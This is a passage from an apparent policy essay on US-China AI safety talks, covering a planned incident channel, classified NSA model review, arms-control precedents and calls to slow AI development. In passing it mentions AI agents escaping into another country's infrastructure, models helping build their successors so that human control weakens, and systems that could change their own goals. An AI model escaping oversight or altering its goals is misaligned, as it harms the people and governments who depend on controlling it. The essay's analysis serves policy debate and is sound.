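The incident channel has more modest aims but runs into the same problem. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent loose in the other's infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. The convincing way would be to hand over the agent's logs, but those would also reveal how the agent got in, what it could do and perhaps which other systems it had tried.

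Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thinks that whether the planned US-China AI incident channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful about the relationship as a whole. He suspects that September's modest results are near the most the two countries can manage, because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue can help build confidence. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead.

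Proving compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage is an old problem, which Weisiger (2024) describes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. An incident channel eases it because each side chooses what to disclose and when, but for the same reason neither side can use the channel to check on the other.

The governments also have to decide what to report. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would answer at each end of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. He considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

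### How domestic review could help

The best evidence that domestic review helps is Triolo's account of what the channel needs. Each government would have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent that no company has reported. In the US, Emil Michael's committee on the Super Intelligence Force is still designing such a reporting system.

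Chinese experts have proposed something similar for their own country. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation and suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. If both countries built such systems for domestic reasons, they would have information to exchange through a shared channel.

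Shared tests are a more distant prospect, though officials have raised the subject. Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Two countries that have never tested a model would have little to exchange on either subject. Comparing methods is safer than comparing results, because an American tester can explain how to build a simulated company network without revealing how well any model did against it.

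Domestic review also trains people who could later inspect AI models under a treaty. Inspectors would need to know how developers hide or overlook a model's abilities, and few people outside the companies have had much practice at spotting this. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions could supply the technical staff for the incident channel. A threshold for domestic review could also give negotiators a starting point, if they were allowed to see it.

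Most of this is still conjecture. No AI agreement has yet come out of a domestic review, and the older cases don't settle the question. The chemical weapons treaty came before the American declarations system, and domestic civilian control of atomic energy did not save the Baruch Plan.

### How it could hinder

Some of the objections concern facts about the American scheme, and others are guesses about how China will react.

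The NSA's benchmark is classified, so China can't match American restraint it doesn't know about or check American claims of restraint. A state could declassify a summary for a negotiation, but the NSA might well object that the summary would reveal which abilities the agency cares about.

The June order also does not restrict the state's own use, and its early access gives defence agencies time to look for offensive uses. In the formula, this raises G, the gain from breaking a later agreement, because the armed forces have already learned what the model can do for them. It is unknown how much G rises, and contractors and armed forces could get early access through ordinary purchases without any review.

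The claim that Beijing will take the NSA's role as preparation for war is more speculative. It fits Jervis's security dilemma, and an American general would probably react the same way if China's military intelligence service tested every Chinese model first. But the Chinese complaints reported around the talks were about other things. In September the foreign ministry rejected calls to slow AI development and warned against spreading panic. In November it and the commerce ministry opposed new American rules on remote access to advanced chips, which Washington had issued three days before the presidents met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. On that evidence, export controls damage the relationship more than the review does, though Chinese officials may have views on the NSA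 that they haven't published.

Coe and Vaynman's theory points to a more predictable drawback of involving defence agencies. Inspections are riskier for a state when they could expose other secrets, especially at military sites, and safer when civilian firms run the site and much about it is already public. An American laboratory that tests models in a civilian building could conceivably admit a Chinese observer for a day, but the NSA could not. Sending NSA staff to watch tests in Shanghai would be no easier, because China would suspect them, perhaps rightly, of spying, much as Iraq suspected the weapons inspectors.

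The harm to arms control seems to come mostly from where the United States has put its review and how much of it is secret. CAISI could run the tests that a foreign government might one day need to see, with the NSA advising on those that need classified knowledge. That would keep most of the domestic safety benefits. It would also make a limit easier to check if the United States and China both wanted one, though it would not make China more willing to accept one.

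### Calls to slow development together

Some of the people who build these models want governments to go much further than an incident channel. In September the heads of American AI companies called for coordination with China on safety standards. DonanımHaber reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both published essays on 30 November arguing for more caution in AI development. Part of the worry is that models are starting to help design and train their successors, which could speed up progress and leave people with less control over it.

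Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people. According to VOA, he wanted researchers to leave the "default path", a much vaguer proposal than a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

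The Chinese experts in Hong Kong disagreed with the companies about how fast AI should develop. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted to restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong thought evidence and market conditions should set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with their own interests. That suspicion is understandable, since the leading companies would be asking their competitors to slow down too. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, agreed that AI had already begun to improve itself, but wanted to focus on how models behave rather than on slowing the work. The experts were also open to cooperating with the United States on safety.

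Trump is no more sympathetic to a joint slowdown, so for now neither government has offered what the companies are asking for. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that the technology needed watching.

A release panel couldn't provide it either, because the panel sees a model late in its development, and a refusal wouldn't stop the company from using the model to build the next one. An agreement on the pace of development would have to cover training in both military and commercial projects. Otherwise companies would slow down while the armed forces carried on with the same chips.

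### What a release panel would still need

Under the tests that separate arms control from security review, the American scheme lacks limits on the state's own forces, reciprocity and outside verification.

If the state also limited its own forces, a finding that a model is dangerous would restrict the government too. For example, if a panel judged a model too good at breaking into hospital networks to release, Cyber Command could no longer use it to attack hospitals. An executive order could introduce such limits, but binding the country to a militarily significant one would take a treaty or further legislation.

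Reciprocity would require China to accept the same limit and both governments to publish the terms. Those terms would have to define a hospital, an attack and the model's part in the attack, and state what each side could do if the other broke the rule. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding includes none of this. The two sides would also have to agree on who moves first, and disagreement over that question contributed to the failure of the atomic talks of 1946.

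Outside verification would be the hardest part to add, but it could begin without inspectors. Hospitals do much of the monitoring for a ban on attacking them, because they usually notice when their systems stop working. Tracing an attack is slower and less certain, and a government that accuses its rival may have to reveal how it knows. Both sides could test published models themselves. They would need to consider joint tests of unreleased models only after that, preferably at a civilian site with no military work in the building.

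The panel's membership would have to change as well. The NSA can judge whether a model is dangerous, but someone should also consider whether a decision would make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could raise that question about export licences until 1999, but no official has that job in the review of AI models.
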